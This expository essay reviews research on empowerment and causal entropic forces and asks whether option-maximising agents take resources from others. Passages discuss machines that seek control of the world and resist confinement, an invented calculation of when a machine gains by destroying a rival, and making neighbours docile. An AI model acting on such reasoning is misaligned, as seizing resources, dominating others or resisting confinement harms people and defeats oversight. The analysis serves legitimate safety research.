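# Do agents rewarded for keeping their options open take resources from other agents?

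## What option-preserving rewards measure, and why they might lead to resource capture

Designers usually steer an artificial agent with a reward, a number that is higher for the outcomes they want. A chess program might get a point for a win, and a delivery robot might get one for each parcel. Some researchers have instead tried option-preserving objectives, which specify no task and score a state by how many futures, or how varied a set of futures, can be reached from it. The two best known are empowerment and causal path entropy. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry into what it later senses. Causal path entropy is the entropy (roughly, the spread) of the paths a system could take from its present state within a fixed time.

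An agent rewarded for keeping its options open harmlessly drifts towards well-connected places when it is alone in a maze. Conflict becomes possible when other agents are present, because much of what keeps one agent's options open (food, space, energy, computing time) is also what another agent needs. Researchers disagree about whether agents with these rewards end up taking such resources from others, and experiments have produced mixed results. The disagreement stems partly from what the rewards measure.

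### Agents, sensors and intrinsic rewards

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, and proposed it as a single utility function for any creature or machine. They define an agent as anything that senses and acts in a loop. Its action, made through an actuator, changes "the rest of the system" (everything except the actuator and sensor), which then produces the next sensor reading. "Sensor" means whichever part of the future state is used to count the agent's options. It might be the agent's own position, the position of a box, or the charge in a battery. In a simulation, the experimenter picks it.

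An intrinsic reward is computed from the agent's own relation to its environment, with no external task or score. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, count a reward as intrinsic if it depends on the agent's policy (its rule for picking actions) or on the probabilities with which one state follows another. A fixed reward of one point for food is not intrinsic by this test, because it stays the same whatever the agent learns and however the world works. A reward equal to the logarithm of the number of cells within reach is intrinsic, because a new wall changes its value. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, is stricter and allows the reward to use only what the agent observes during its lifetime. By that standard, an agent whose programmer gives it the true rules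 of its world, including the rules by which other agents move, does not have a fully intrinsic reward.

The earliest papers on empowerment already linked having options to having resources. Klyubin and colleagues started from the observation that animals strive for domination, and people and states for money, power and control. They also cited the board game Othello, where a player with more available moves is generally better off. In *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv argued that sugar around a bacterium, rank in a group of chimpanzees and money in a bank account all give their owners more options. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) adds the example of becoming a gang leader. Rank and leadership are positional goods, so one chimpanzee can move up only if another moves down. But the experiments in the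 two 2005 papers had only a single agent, with no rivals, on a grid with a box, a maze or a signal source.

### From entropy to empowerment

The definition needs three quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has one bit of entropy, ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 bits, and a certain outcome has none. Mutual information, $I(A;S')$, is the amount by which knowing the action $A$ reduces uncertainty about the later sensor reading $S'$. Channel capacity is the largest value that mutual information can take over all possible ways of choosing the action. Empowerment treats the world as a communication channel that runs from the agent's actuator to its own sensor, and is the capacity of that channel:

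$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$$

Usually $A$ is a sequence of $n$ actions and $S'$ is the reading $n$ steps later, so $n$ is the horizon, or how many steps ahead the agent counts its options. An agent with a hundred actions whose results all look the same has zero empowerment, while one that can reliably bring about two distinguishable states has one bit.

The maximum in the formula is over actions the agent *could* take. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, stress that the agent does not act on the distribution that achieves this maximum. In the usual set-up, it calculates the empowerment of the state each available action would lead to and picks the action with the highest value. Effective empowerment drops the maximum and measures only the information that the agent's actual policy carries into later states, so it can never exceed empowerment.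 The difference matters for resources because an agent rewarded for empowerment collects the full reward for holding something even if it never uses it.

In a deterministic world, each action has exactly one result, and the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. An agent on an open grid that can step in four directions or stay put can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ cells in $n$ steps. That gives five cells in one step (2.32 bits) and 61 in five steps (5.93 bits). Klyubin and colleagues then added a box to the grid. When the box was immovable, it blocked some paths and lowered five-step empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. When the agent could both push and see the box, empowerment nearby rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could now reach many combinations of its own position and the box's. They called the box an extra reservoir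 of empowerment. When the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment returned to 5.93 bits everywhere on the grid.

So the same object can be worth nearly two bits or nothing, depending on the sensor. The reward gives an agent no reason to take a resource that doesn't affect what it senses, even indirectly. A horizon that is too short or too long can also remove the incentive. A box more than $n$ steps away does not affect the reward, while a very long horizon can erase the differences between places. Salge and colleagues point out that in a maze of 100 cells, an agent that looks 100 steps ahead can reach every cell from every other, so all cells score the same.

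### Other agents as noise

Mutual information has a second form, which brings out what happens when the world is not deterministic:

$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S'\mid A)$$

The first term is the variety of what the agent may later sense. The second, which is subtracted from the first, is the uncertainty that remains once the agent's actions are known. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes the combination as variety together with controllability. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, similarly explain that random drift adds nothing to empowerment, however many states it visits.

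Another agent's behaviour enters through that second term. Suppose one agent sets a switch to left or right, and a second agent may then flip it. If the second agent never flips the switch, or always does, the first has one bit. If it flips the switch on a coin toss, the final position still varies by one full bit, but none of that variety comes from the first agent, whose empowerment is zero. With a flip one time in ten it has about 0.53 bits. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, write this dependence into the definition. They average the world's response over the other agent's policy $\pi_r$:

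$$p(s'\mid s,a_h)=\sum_{a_r}\pi_r(a_r\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_h,a_r)$$

Here $a_h$ is the action of the agent whose empowerment is being measured, and $a_r$ is the other agent's action. The other agent's policy is therefore part of the channel, and changing that policy alone can raise or lower the first agent's empowerment.

Salge, Glackin and Polani, in *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (2013), tested the consequence in a flat continuous world with two disc-shaped agents on a collision course. They sampled 625 sequences of four turns for the first agent, simulated each ten times, and estimated its empowerment from the results. When the second agent moved in a straight line that the first could predict, most of the empowerment-maximising agent's paths ended in a collision. When the second agent turned at random, only three of the plotted paths did. The collisions were elastic and did no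 damage, so the noise caused the avoidance. The experiment included no resource, and it shows only withdrawal. An agent can also get rid of noise by disabling its source, but this world offered no way to do that.

Path entropy treats the same noise differently. The maximum occupancy principle of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, a relative of causal path entropy that looks over an unlimited but discounted future, pays the agent at each step

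$$\alpha H(A\mid s)+\beta H(S'\mid s,a)$$

with $\alpha$ positive and $\beta$ zero or more. The second entropy is the one that empowerment *subtracts*, the uncertainty left after the action. With $\beta$ above zero, randomness counts as variety whoever causes it. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues built a four-room world in which one room moved the agent about at random. As they raised $\beta$, the agent spent more time there. The attraction had a limit, since the agent also needed food to keep moving, and depending on how heavily it discounted the future the noisy room could repel it instead. Causal path entropy likewise makes no deduction for variety that the agent did not cause. An unpredictable neighbour is a nuisance under empowerment and may be an asset under path entropy, so a finding about one reward does not carry over to the other.

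The two rewards also produce different foraging. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) put a single agent on a five-by-five grid with food in two opposite corners. The agent had to visit a corner to find out whether it had food. The maximum occupancy agent kept switching between the two corners, while the empowerment agent mostly stayed around one. This difference doesn't clearly make either agent greedier, because the agent that stays leaves the other corner free but occupies its own for good. The grid had no other agents, so the experiment can't show which of these effects would matter.

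### Six tokens

In an invented example of the argument for resource capture, two agents, Red and Blue, have six tokens between them. Before the horizon, each can spend any number of its tokens, and each senses how many it has spent. An agent with $k$ tokens can therefore reach $k+1$ distinguishable states (from none spent to all $k$ spent), which gives it $\log_2(k+1)$ bits.

| Red's tokens | Blue's tokens | Red's bits | Blue's bits | Sum |
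|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.32 | 1.58 | 3.91 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.58 | 1.00 | 3.58 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.81 | 0.00 | 2.81 |

If Red maximises its own empowerment and can take tokens from Blue without penalty, it takes all of them, because its reward does not include Blue's empowerment. Each token adds less to Red's empowerment than the one before and reduces Blue's by more. The last one adds 0.22 bits to Red's and removes a whole bit from Blue's. Blue ends with zero empowerment, which Salge and colleagues treat in their introduction as equivalent to an agent's death.

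This is egoistic maximisation. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) contrasts it with altruistic maximisation, in which an agent acts to raise another agent's empowerment. An altruistic Red would hand over everything, and the total would again be 2.81 bits. Only an agent that maximised the sum of both agents' empowerment would choose the even split.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions, as changing them one at a time shows. Suppose first that an agent can use at most three tokens, perhaps because it can spend one per step and looks only three steps ahead. Red then has two bits whether it holds three tokens or six, so it no longer has a reason to take Blue's. It has no reason to leave them alone either, so even a slight advantage or disadvantage to taking them would decide what it does. If there were only four tokens in total, the cap would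 not protect Blue, because Red would still take three.

If the cap is removed, Blue spends as many of its tokens as Red asks it to, and Red senses Blue's spending as well as its own, then Red can bring about $(k+1)(7-k)$ different results when it holds $k$ tokens. With three tokens each, Red can bring about 16 results, which gives it four bits of empowerment, compared with 2.81 bits if it holds all six. The incentive is now reversed, and a Red that started with all six tokens would give Blue three to increase its own empowerment. Blue's empowerment would then be two bits, because empowerment is calculated from what Blue could do, even though Red decides what Blue actually does.

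Red gains more from capture if Blue is unpredictable. Suppose Blue spends a random number of its tokens, from none to all with equal probability, and Red's sensor shows only the total that both have spent. With three tokens each, the best Red can do is spend either none or all three. The reading is then ambiguous a quarter of the time, and Red's empowerment falls from two bits to 0.75. Taking Blue's tokens still raises it to 2.81. The gain from capture therefore rises from 0.81 bits in the original example to 2.06, because Red both gains tokens and removes a source of noise. If Red could instead move to a place where Blue's spending did not affect its sensor, it would recover its two bits without taking Blue's tokens, much as the agent in the collision experiment steered clear.

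### Capture, overuse and crowding out

"Taking resources" can mean three things, which need not occur together. Resource capture happens when one agent takes or holds a shared resource, leaving less for others to use. Overuse happens when agents' combined consumption depletes a shared resource, whether or not any of them ends up holding it. Crowding out happens when one agent's behaviour leaves another able to reach fewer futures.

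The token example shows that capture and crowding out can occur separately. If tokens beyond three are useless and Blue has five, Red can capture two without reducing Blue's options. If Red spends at random and muddles Blue's sensor, Blue's empowerment drops to 0.75 bits even though Red has taken none of its tokens, so Blue is crowded out without capture. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a clear example of overuse, which it calls "competitive resource overreach". Five service agents share one server, each requests the computing power that is best for itself, and together they can overload it even if none of them comes out ahead. Those agents maximise utility and do not have option-preserving rewards. In some settings, empowerment may even discourage overuse, since spending a token usually gives up options that keeping it would preserve, and hoarding is the more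 natural concern there.

Whether one agent crowds out another also depends on the measure used, because having influence, which empowerment measures in bits, is different from being able to get what one wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the link between a person's goals and the outcomes can be changed so that every attempt produces the wrong result, while the trajectory still reveals just as much about which goal the person was pursuing. They also show that a machine that maximises a person's empowerment can prefer to give that person wide influence over things irrelevant to every goal they might have. In simulations with random one-step environments, their measures correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. An experiment that finds no harm to another agent's empowerment therefore does not show that the agent can still do what it needs to do.

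### Three strengths of the prediction

The claim that option-preserving rewards lead to capture comes in three strengths, and writers on both sides slide between them.

The weakest claim is that these rewards can cause capture. The first version of the token example already settles this for ideal agents, and one well-built experiment would settle it for agents that have to learn. The conditional claim is that these rewards cause capture under conditions that can be stated in advance. The examples so far suggest several: the sensor registers the resource or its effects within the horizon, more of the resource opens more distinguishable futures, the agent gives up little to take it, and the other agent would not be more useful to the taker if it kept the resource. The strongest claim is that these rewards cause capture in general, across most environments where agents share something scarce.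 The examples of the capped tokens and the helpful Blue show that they don't always cause capture. Whether they usually do is harder to test, because that requires an account of which environments are typical, and a handful of grid worlds does not provide one.

All three are claims about cause, and capture alone is weak evidence of it. An agent that earns one point per token would also take all six. It would keep taking tokens even if those beyond three were useless, when an empowerment maximiser would have no reason to take more, and it would leave the helpful Blue with none, when an empowerment maximiser would share. But an empowerment maximiser would take more than an agent that needs one token for one job. There is already a related general claim about ordinary goals, stated in terms of POWER, the average value an optimal agent can obtain from a state over many possible goals. If agents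 with ordinary goals take just as much, the option-preserving reward makes no difference.

### Other agents as a brake, and as a source of options

The opposing prediction is that other agents will restrain an option-preserving agent, or that it will gain more from leaving them able to act than from depriving them of resources. Salge and colleagues' introduction reports mixed results from early work with several agents. Some situations resemble zero-sum games, while in others every agent ends up with high empowerment even though each maximises only its own. In one grid world from 2007, agents could sense only how many others lay in each direction. An agent therefore needed others nearby to perceive its options, because in empty space it sensed nothing it could influence, but in a crowd it could not move. The populations evolved into structured groups between these extremes.

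A September 2026 research agenda by Belikov, of the SingularityNET Foundation, contains both predictions. It starts from a familiar failure of information-based rewards, in which an agent finds an object with many controllable settings, such as an elaborate switch, and plays with it for ever. Belikov suggests that other agents can act as a "natural brake" on this. Their behaviour adds noise that makes the object harder to control, their competition forces the agent to look for new niches or defend its old one, and the environment keeps changing as they learn.

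But a brake on *fixation* does not necessarily prevent capture, since an agent that defends its niche against a competitor is keeping others from using a resource. Belikov also lists cases where the brake fails. If the other agents are highly regular or submissive, the agent's empowerment can stay high. If agents tacitly divide the territory, each keeps a private toy. This division looks peaceful, but it may be fair or very unequal. The submissive case is more worrying because, if docile neighbours are good for an agent's empowerment, making neighbours docile is one way to increase it. That last inference goes beyond Belikov's text, though it follows from the subtraction of $H(S'\mid A)$.

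Belikov bases his case for cooperation on communication. If two agents take turns sending messages, and each replies predictably to a given message, each can earn the logarithm of the number of available messages. With eight messages, each earns three bits without taking anything from the other. Belikov considers it a defect that the exchange need not accomplish anything else. If replying uses energy, an agent may also decline to answer, which lowers the other's empowerment. Belikov distinguishes an agent's own empowerment from the empowerment it transfers to others and from the joint empowerment of a group. He warns that a group does not necessarily maximise its joint empowerment when each member maximises its own. Drawing on biology, he expects that self-empowerment may lead to competition, domination or silence, and possibly to cooperation.

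These are conjectures, and Belikov proposes experiments but reports no results. One experiment is set in a predator–prey world where hunger makes an agent's movements weaker and noisier. Food earns no direct reward, but it restores the agent's control, so an empowerment maximiser should learn to seek it. If resource capture happens at all, it should appear in a setting close to this one. Belikov plans to measure the agent's energy, the time it spends on toys, how much ground it covers, when it starts chasing prey and how quickly it recovers from hunger, but not how much food or freedom of action is left for the other predators.

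## Causal entropic forces and the dispute over what they imply for other agents

Thirteen years before Belikov's proposal, Wissner-Gross and Freer's *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013) put two option-preserving agents into the same simulation, where they appeared to cooperate. Alex Wissner-Gross, a physicist, has since used the same principle to explain both why a machine might try to take control of the world and why it would avoid damaging it. Whether the experiment supports either view depends on what the two agents were maximising.

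### A force towards more futures

Physicists already knew of entropic forces. A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its long molecules have many more ways of being crumpled than of being straight. Wissner-Gross and Freer kept the idea but counted whole paths into the future where the older theory counts momentary arrangements. Their causal path entropy is

$$S_c(X,\tau) = -k_B\int \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\,\ln \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\,\mathcal{D}x(t)$$

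Here $x(0)$ is the system's present state, $x(t)$ is one path it might take from there, and $\tau$ is the horizon, the length of time each path covers. $X$ is the set of all paths that start at $x(0)$. $\Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))$ is the probability of a path given that start, averaged over everything the surroundings might do in that time, and the integral with $\mathcal{D}x(t)$ sums over all possible paths. Boltzmann's constant, $k_B$, only converts the result into physical units. Apart from $k_B$ and the natural logarithm, this is the ordinary entropy formula applied to paths, so a system with eight equally likely paths has three bits of entropy when measured in bits.

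The causal entropic force pushes the system towards states from which this entropy is higher:

$$F(X_0,\tau) = T_c\,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)\big|_{X_0}$$

The gradient $\nabla_X S_c$ at the present state $X_0$ points in the direction in which path entropy rises fastest. The causal path temperature $T_c$ sets the strength of the force. For a body that receives random kicks from a heat bath, Wissner-Gross and Freer show that the force is an average over the possible first kicks, each weighted by the diversity of the long paths that follow it. An agent could approximate the force by simulating many random futures and moving in the direction that led to the most varied ones.

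The force vanishes if the horizon shrinks to zero, if the system and its surroundings are fully deterministic, or if the dynamics are the same at every location. No force therefore acts on an agent in an endless empty plain. In the letter's examples, interesting behaviour appeared only when the force was strong compared with the system's internal energies and the horizon was long compared with the time its natural movements take. For a hanging pole, the horizon had to be longer than the time the pole takes to swing through a half-circle.

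### From a box to a string puzzle

In the simplest demonstration, the force pushed a particle in a two-dimensional box to the centre, the point farthest from the walls. In the second demonstration, the force acted only on a cart with a pole hanging from it, and the cart swung the pole up and balanced it. The upright position keeps options open because the pole can swing from there to any other angle with little energy. A spinning pole would also reach every angle, but mostly with momentum in one direction, which allows fewer kinds of path.

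The tool-use puzzle had a large disc, the "animal", and two small ones. One small disc was trapped in a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter, and the other lay outside. Under the causal entropic force, the large disc knocked the loose disc into the tube, where it hit the trapped disc and released it. The large disc could then push the freed disc about. Every disc's movements count towards the entropy, so releasing the trapped disc increases the total even if the large disc has no more room than before.

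In the cooperation puzzle, two discs sat in separate compartments. Each could push down on a handle at one end of a string, which ran round a movable bar holding a third disc out of reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and the drag so that pushing at the same time pulled the third disc much harder than pushing alone or at different times. They also started the two discs at unequal positions, so that one pushing too early could pull the string away from the other. The discs lined up, pushed down together and brought the third disc within reach, where both knocked it around.

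### One entropy or two

Wissner-Gross and Freer's formulas suggest that the two discs in their puzzle share one objective, although the phrase they use, "independent causal entropic forcing", sounds like two agents each looking after its own future. They state that path diversity covers all the degrees of freedom (the independent ways of moving) of the system, not only those of the parts that the force acts on. If the system is the whole puzzle, one entropy covers both discs, the string, the handles and the target. The force on each disc is the slope of that shared entropy as that disc moves. "Independent" then means that each disc receives its own push.

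The wording might also mean that each disc's force comes from a separate calculation that leaves out the forcing on the other disc. Even then, both calculations would include the movements of both discs. An agent with separate interests would count only its own movements, or what it could itself bring about, and the letter describes no such agent. Under the published formulas, the discs are more like two parts of one agent than two separate agents. With the six tokens, a shared objective of this kind would produce the even split.

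Even if each disc had maximized its own entropy, the puzzle would be poor evidence about whether agents take resources from each other. Neither disc could easily get the target alone, and neither could keep the other from touching it afterwards. A version in which the target ended up in only one compartment would have tested whether a disc pushes when the other would get the target, and what the disc that gets it does next.

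Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, extended the principle to group choice, again with one entropy for the whole group. In their toy example, eight agents choose between two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other to one, but the agents don't know which is which. If each agent is equally likely to reach each final option, all eight choose the same door about 17% of the time, compared with 0.8% if each tossed a coin. An option in the model does not run out when several agents take it, so this apparent solidarity arises without competition for options. Mann and Garnett also acknowledge that they have no clear way to represent a group whose members want different things.

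### Control, reversibility and rivals

Wissner-Gross drew larger conclusions in a 2013 interview, io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*. He suggested that intelligence may emerge from "the effort of trying to take control of the world", whereas the usual fear is that people will build a very intelligent machine that then decides to take over. He also expected such machines to resist confinement, because it would leave them fewer possible futures. He said that in an early version of the balancing experiment, an agent on a pogo stick had found a pattern of bouncing that broke the simulation.

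Asked whether such a machine would be friendly, Wissner-Gross said there was no universal answer yet. He did not think zero-sum competition was inevitable, and said cooperation should emerge by itself if it opened more futures than competition. This is almost true by definition for an agent that maximises futures, but it doesn't show how often cooperation opens more of them. His only example was the string puzzle, in which he and Freer had set the masses so that the agents gained by pushing together.

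The interview and a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's start-up, Entropica, went well beyond the letter. The science writer Philip Ball had defended the letter against Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who complained that its physics was made up. In *Stuck in the middle again*, Ball (2013) still thought it reasonable to ask what would happen if particles followed such a rule. But he found the video over the top, and asked whether the software had made money trading stocks or had only done passably in a simple simulated market.

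In *Engines Of Freedom*, an essay for the website Edge, Wissner-Gross argues that an intelligent machine would avoid destructive acts because they tend to be hard to reverse and so reduce future freedom of action. This holds only if the machine counts the futures that are lost. If it counts only its own movements, it has no such reason to avoid burning down a library it never visits.

The argument also applies much better to destruction than to capture. Suppose Red takes Blue's three tokens and can hand them back at any time. Red has closed off none of its own futures, and it now decides whether Blue gets the tokens back. A preference for reversible acts would steer a machine away from destroying things and towards locking them up. If a living Blue adds to the futures Red counts, this preference would protect Blue's life but not its share of the resources.

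Even destruction can pay if the other agent is dangerous. In an invented case, a machine has 16 equally likely futures while a rival is around and eight if it destroys the rival. With probability $p$, the rival disables the machine first, leaving it a single future. The machine's path entropy with the rival alive is

$$h(p) + 4(1-p)$$

bits, where $h(p)$ is the entropy of the attack itself, as an event that may or may not happen. Destroying the rival leaves three bits. The machine does better to destroy it once $p$ is above one half. If uncertainty about the attack did not count as variety, the threshold would be one quarter. Path entropy makes the machine more tolerant of a dangerous neighbour here, for the odd reason that not knowing whether it will be attacked adds to its score. The calculation also assumes that the machine is strong enough to destroy the rival safely. Against an equal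 opponent, the attempt might itself end in the single future that the machine is trying to avoid.

Wissner-Gross gives two further arguments for expecting machines to behave well. The first is that they will need to understand people in order to collaborate with them, but this holds only while people can do something the machines cannot do more efficiently. The second is that even a selfish machine should treat humans well, because doing so makes it more likely that it lives in a universe where higher intelligences treat *it* well. This second argument needs a different theory of choice, because causal path entropy depends on what can follow from the present state, and an act does not increase it merely by being a good sign about what superior beings are like. Wissner-Gross also suggests, for safety, that designers might have machines maximise humanity's freedom instead of their own, which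 would hardly be necessary if the arguments for restraint were secure.

Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the 2013 letter and concludes, more pessimistically, that an agent will increase its own options and reduce those of agents that compete with it. He supports this with an Othello program he wrote in 1980. The program scored a board by adding up several features, and it learned how much weight to give each. It improved greatly when Hibbard added a feature for the number of moves open to the program minus the number open to its opponent. After that, nobody in his university department could beat it, and people playing it often had only one or two legal moves.

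The program is good evidence that restricting an opponent helps to win at Othello, but weaker evidence about option-preserving rewards, because Hibbard himself chose to subtract the opponent's available moves from the program's own. The program could learn how much weight to give the difference, but it received the two counts as a single feature, so it could not learn to value its own moves and ignore the opponent's. It was also playing to win, rather than just to keep its options open. An agent rewarded only for its own available moves would restrict its opponent only when doing so gave it more moves.

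Hibbard's general argument also concerns agents that maximise some utility and value options as a means to it. It applies only if the other agent is a competitor whose options threaten that utility, and if there is an easy way to remove those options. Superior strength makes this easier. The AI server in his main example, which talks to everyone through an electronic companion, can limit its users' choices by not mentioning some of them or by stirring up peer pressure from friends. It would then be crowding out its users without taking their resources. Hibbard allows that cooperation will sometimes serve an agent best, so he and Wissner-Gross disagree less about the principle than about whether such agents would live in a world like Othello or one like the string puzzle.

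Wissner-Gross presents financial trading as a preview in both pieces. In the interview, he describes trading programs that compete for scarce resources and have become somewhat apathetic to the human economy. In the essay, he says wealth is arguably just a measure of freedom. But trading programs pursue profit, so if they ignore everyone else, an ordinary goal was enough to cause it.

### Walls that bounce and walls that end a path

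These arguments assume that the force exists. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that in the letter's own examples it should be zero.

He considers a system that moves in small time steps. At each step, its state changes by a predictable amount, which may depend on where it is, plus random noise. If the next state depends only on the present one, the entropy of a whole path is the sum of the uncertainties at the separate steps:

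$$S(x_0)=s_0(x_0)+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\int q(x_t\mid x_0)\,s_t(x_t)\,dx_t$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $q(x_t\mid x_0)$ is the probability of being at $x_t$ after $t$ steps, and $s_t(x_t)$ is the uncertainty about the next step. With Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of variance $\nu$ in one dimension, that uncertainty is $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\nu)+\tfrac12$. The predictable part of the movement does not affect this uncertainty, because it shifts the bell curve without widening it. If $\nu$ is the same everywhere, every step adds the same amount, so the total does not depend on the starting point. Its gradient is then zero, and so is the force. Using very short steps does not fix this, because the entropy then diverges. A relative entropy could replace it, but that would require a reference process, which the letter does not specify.

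The result is less strange in a corridor. Suppose a walker tosses a coin at each step to decide between left and right. Three steps give eight equally likely paths, or three bits of entropy. If a toss towards a wall leaves the walker where it is, standing still and moving away are still different outcomes, so even a walker right next to the wall has three bits. But if touching the wall ends the walk, a walker one step away has only two bits, because half its paths stop at once. Two steps away it has 2.75 bits, and from three steps onwards it has the full three. The entropic force therefore pushes the walker towards the middle only when touching the wall ends the walk.

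Kappen makes the same distinction for the letter's simulations. Absorbing walls could create a force, and the behaviour would then come entirely from the system's contact with them. But the simulations used elastic walls, which send a particle along the mirror image of the path it would otherwise have taken, so no variety of paths is lost. Wissner-Gross and Freer confined their systems to a bounded region because the force vanishes unless something breaks the symmetry. If Kappen is right, a boundary that only reflects does not break it.

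Kappen allows one exception. If some of the movements are hidden, the visible ones no longer depend only on their own present state, and the sum above fails. He thinks this might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, though not the box or the pole. This is hard to accept, because the letter states that diversity covers every degree of freedom. That statement also creates a problem for the cooperation result. Counting every degree of freedom gives the discs a shared objective and, on Kappen's argument, removes the force. Hiding some movements might restore the force, but then the formula in the letter no longer describes what the discs were maximising.

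The distinction between elastic and absorbing walls matters when the obstacle is another agent. A neighbour acts as an absorbing wall if it can kill or permanently trap the agent. If it merely bounces off the agent, it acts as an elastic wall, and true path entropy gives no reason to avoid it, let alone to capture its space.

Simulations can produce a causal entropic force by measuring a substitute for entropy. Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2017), in *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour*, placed up to 800 disc-shaped agents in a square 80 disc-widths across. Each agent sampled random paths for itself, treating the others as fixed obstacles, and moved towards more varied ones. The substitute for entropy was how widely each sampled path spread out in space. Neighbours reduced that spread, so the agents affected one another once their sampled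 paths overlapped.

Unlike the two discs with the string, each of these agents calculated its own movements separately. With a look-ahead of 0.8 disc-widths, they stayed scattered at random. At 3.2 they formed short chains, at 5.6 a labyrinth, and at about ten the walls of large cells. The agents could compete only for space. Hornischer and colleagues measured the patterns and the correlations between neighbours' positions, but not how much room each agent ended up with. Agents that maximise path entropy over what they perceive of their surroundings can also form flocks, as in *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (2023).

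### A mouse, a cat and a pet

The maximum occupancy principle of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues applies path entropy to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns or computes the policy that earns the most reward over time. The value of a state is the discounted sum of expected future rewards, where $\alpha$ again weights the variety of the agent's actions and $\beta$ the unpredictability of their results. Kappen's proof does not apply directly, because the agent chooses how random its actions are and may have more actions available in some states than in others. But a version of his point about boundaries still holds, since if the agent has nine moves in every state, it cannot die, and $\beta$ is zero, then every state has the same value and the best policy is to wander at random.

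A dead agent has only one option, staying dead, so its state has no value, while any state in which the agent can still choose has more. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say the principle contains an implicit survival instinct. Kiefer traces the agents' apparent goals to this instinct and argues that the instinct comes from how the model divides the world into actions and states.

Hunger then makes food valuable to the agent. In a world with four rooms and a food source in a corner of each, the occupancy agent stored up energy and visited all four rooms, heading almost straight for food when it ran low. An agent rewarded for food stayed near one source most of the time. The occupancy agent could hold at most 100 units of energy, so, like the agent that can use only three tokens, it gained nothing by collecting more once it was full, and there were no other agents to take food from.

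Two experiments added a second creature. In the first, the occupancy agent was a mouse in a grid with one food source, an obstacle, and a home that a cat could not enter. The cat tended to move towards the mouse, and the mouse died if they met. Each visit to the food filled the mouse's energy store. The mouse often teased the cat into chasing it round the obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It kept away from the cat when it had plenty of energy, but risked being caught when it was close to starving.

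The mouse manipulated the cat to get at the food, but the cat did not eat the food and so lost nothing by being led away from it. For comparison, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave another mouse one point for every step it stayed alive, and added enough random actions to match the occupancy mouse's average lifespan. This mouse also circled the obstacle, but it went clockwise in 90% of cases, whereas the occupancy mouse went both ways about equally often. A reward for survival was therefore enough to produce the luring, and the option-preserving reward made it more varied.

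In the second experiment, the agent shared a grid with a pet that moved at random. By pressing a lever in one corner, the agent could open or close a fence that confined the pet but never blocked the agent. The state included the pet's position. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, the fence was open about half the time, and the pet spent most of each 2,000-step episode in the part of the grid where it had started. As $\beta$ rose, the agent left the fence open for longer, and at $\beta=1$ it was open nearly all the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, since the agent gives up the variety that working the lever would add to its actions, and the pet gains room to move.

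The effect depends on the pet moving unpredictably. A pet with nine equally likely moves adds 3.17 bits of uncertainty per step. A pet against a closed fence has only six moves and adds 2.58 bits. Opening the fence restores the difference, which the agent receives as reward if $\beta$ is above zero. If the pet had walked to its food bowl by a route the agent could predict, it would have added no entropy with the fence open or closed, and the agent would have had no reason to let it through. The agent lost no food or space by freeing the pet, so the experiment cannot show what it would do for a competitor.

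A negative $\beta$, which favours predictable outcomes, could reverse the result. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that a negative $\beta$ approximates empowerment, but they report the pet experiment only for values from zero to one. Below zero, the pet's random movements would lower the agent's reward, so the agent would have a reason to keep the fence shut.

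## Agents that block one another's movement

Two agents in a corridor compete for space, and each can block the other, whereas the fence in the pet experiment could block only the pet. An agent standing on a tile keeps everyone else off it and frees it by stepping away, so space is about the simplest resource for an agent to capture. Much of the early work on empowerment in such settings comes from Philippe Capdepuy, who worked at the University of Hertfordshire with Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, two of the three researchers who introduced empowerment.

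### Two senders on one channel

For a single agent, empowerment is the capacity of the channel from its actions to its sensor. *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2012) treats two agents in one environment as two senders on one channel. Agents A and B act at the same time, and $p(r\mid a,b)$ is the probability that actions $a$ and $b$ lead to state $r$. Both agents then observe the full state. The model covers a single step from a fixed starting position.

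The capacity region is the set of all pairs of rates, in bits per step, that the two agents can achieve together. If $R$ is the resulting state, and $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two agents' rates, the region obeys three limits:

$$R_A \le I(A;R\mid B),\qquad R_B \le I(B;R\mid A),\qquad R_A+R_B \le I(A,B;R)$$

$I(A;R\mid B)$ is how much information the result contains about A's action once B's action is known. The sum is limited because both agents' information has to pass through the same state of the world. If that state can hold only a little information, more control for A means less for B.

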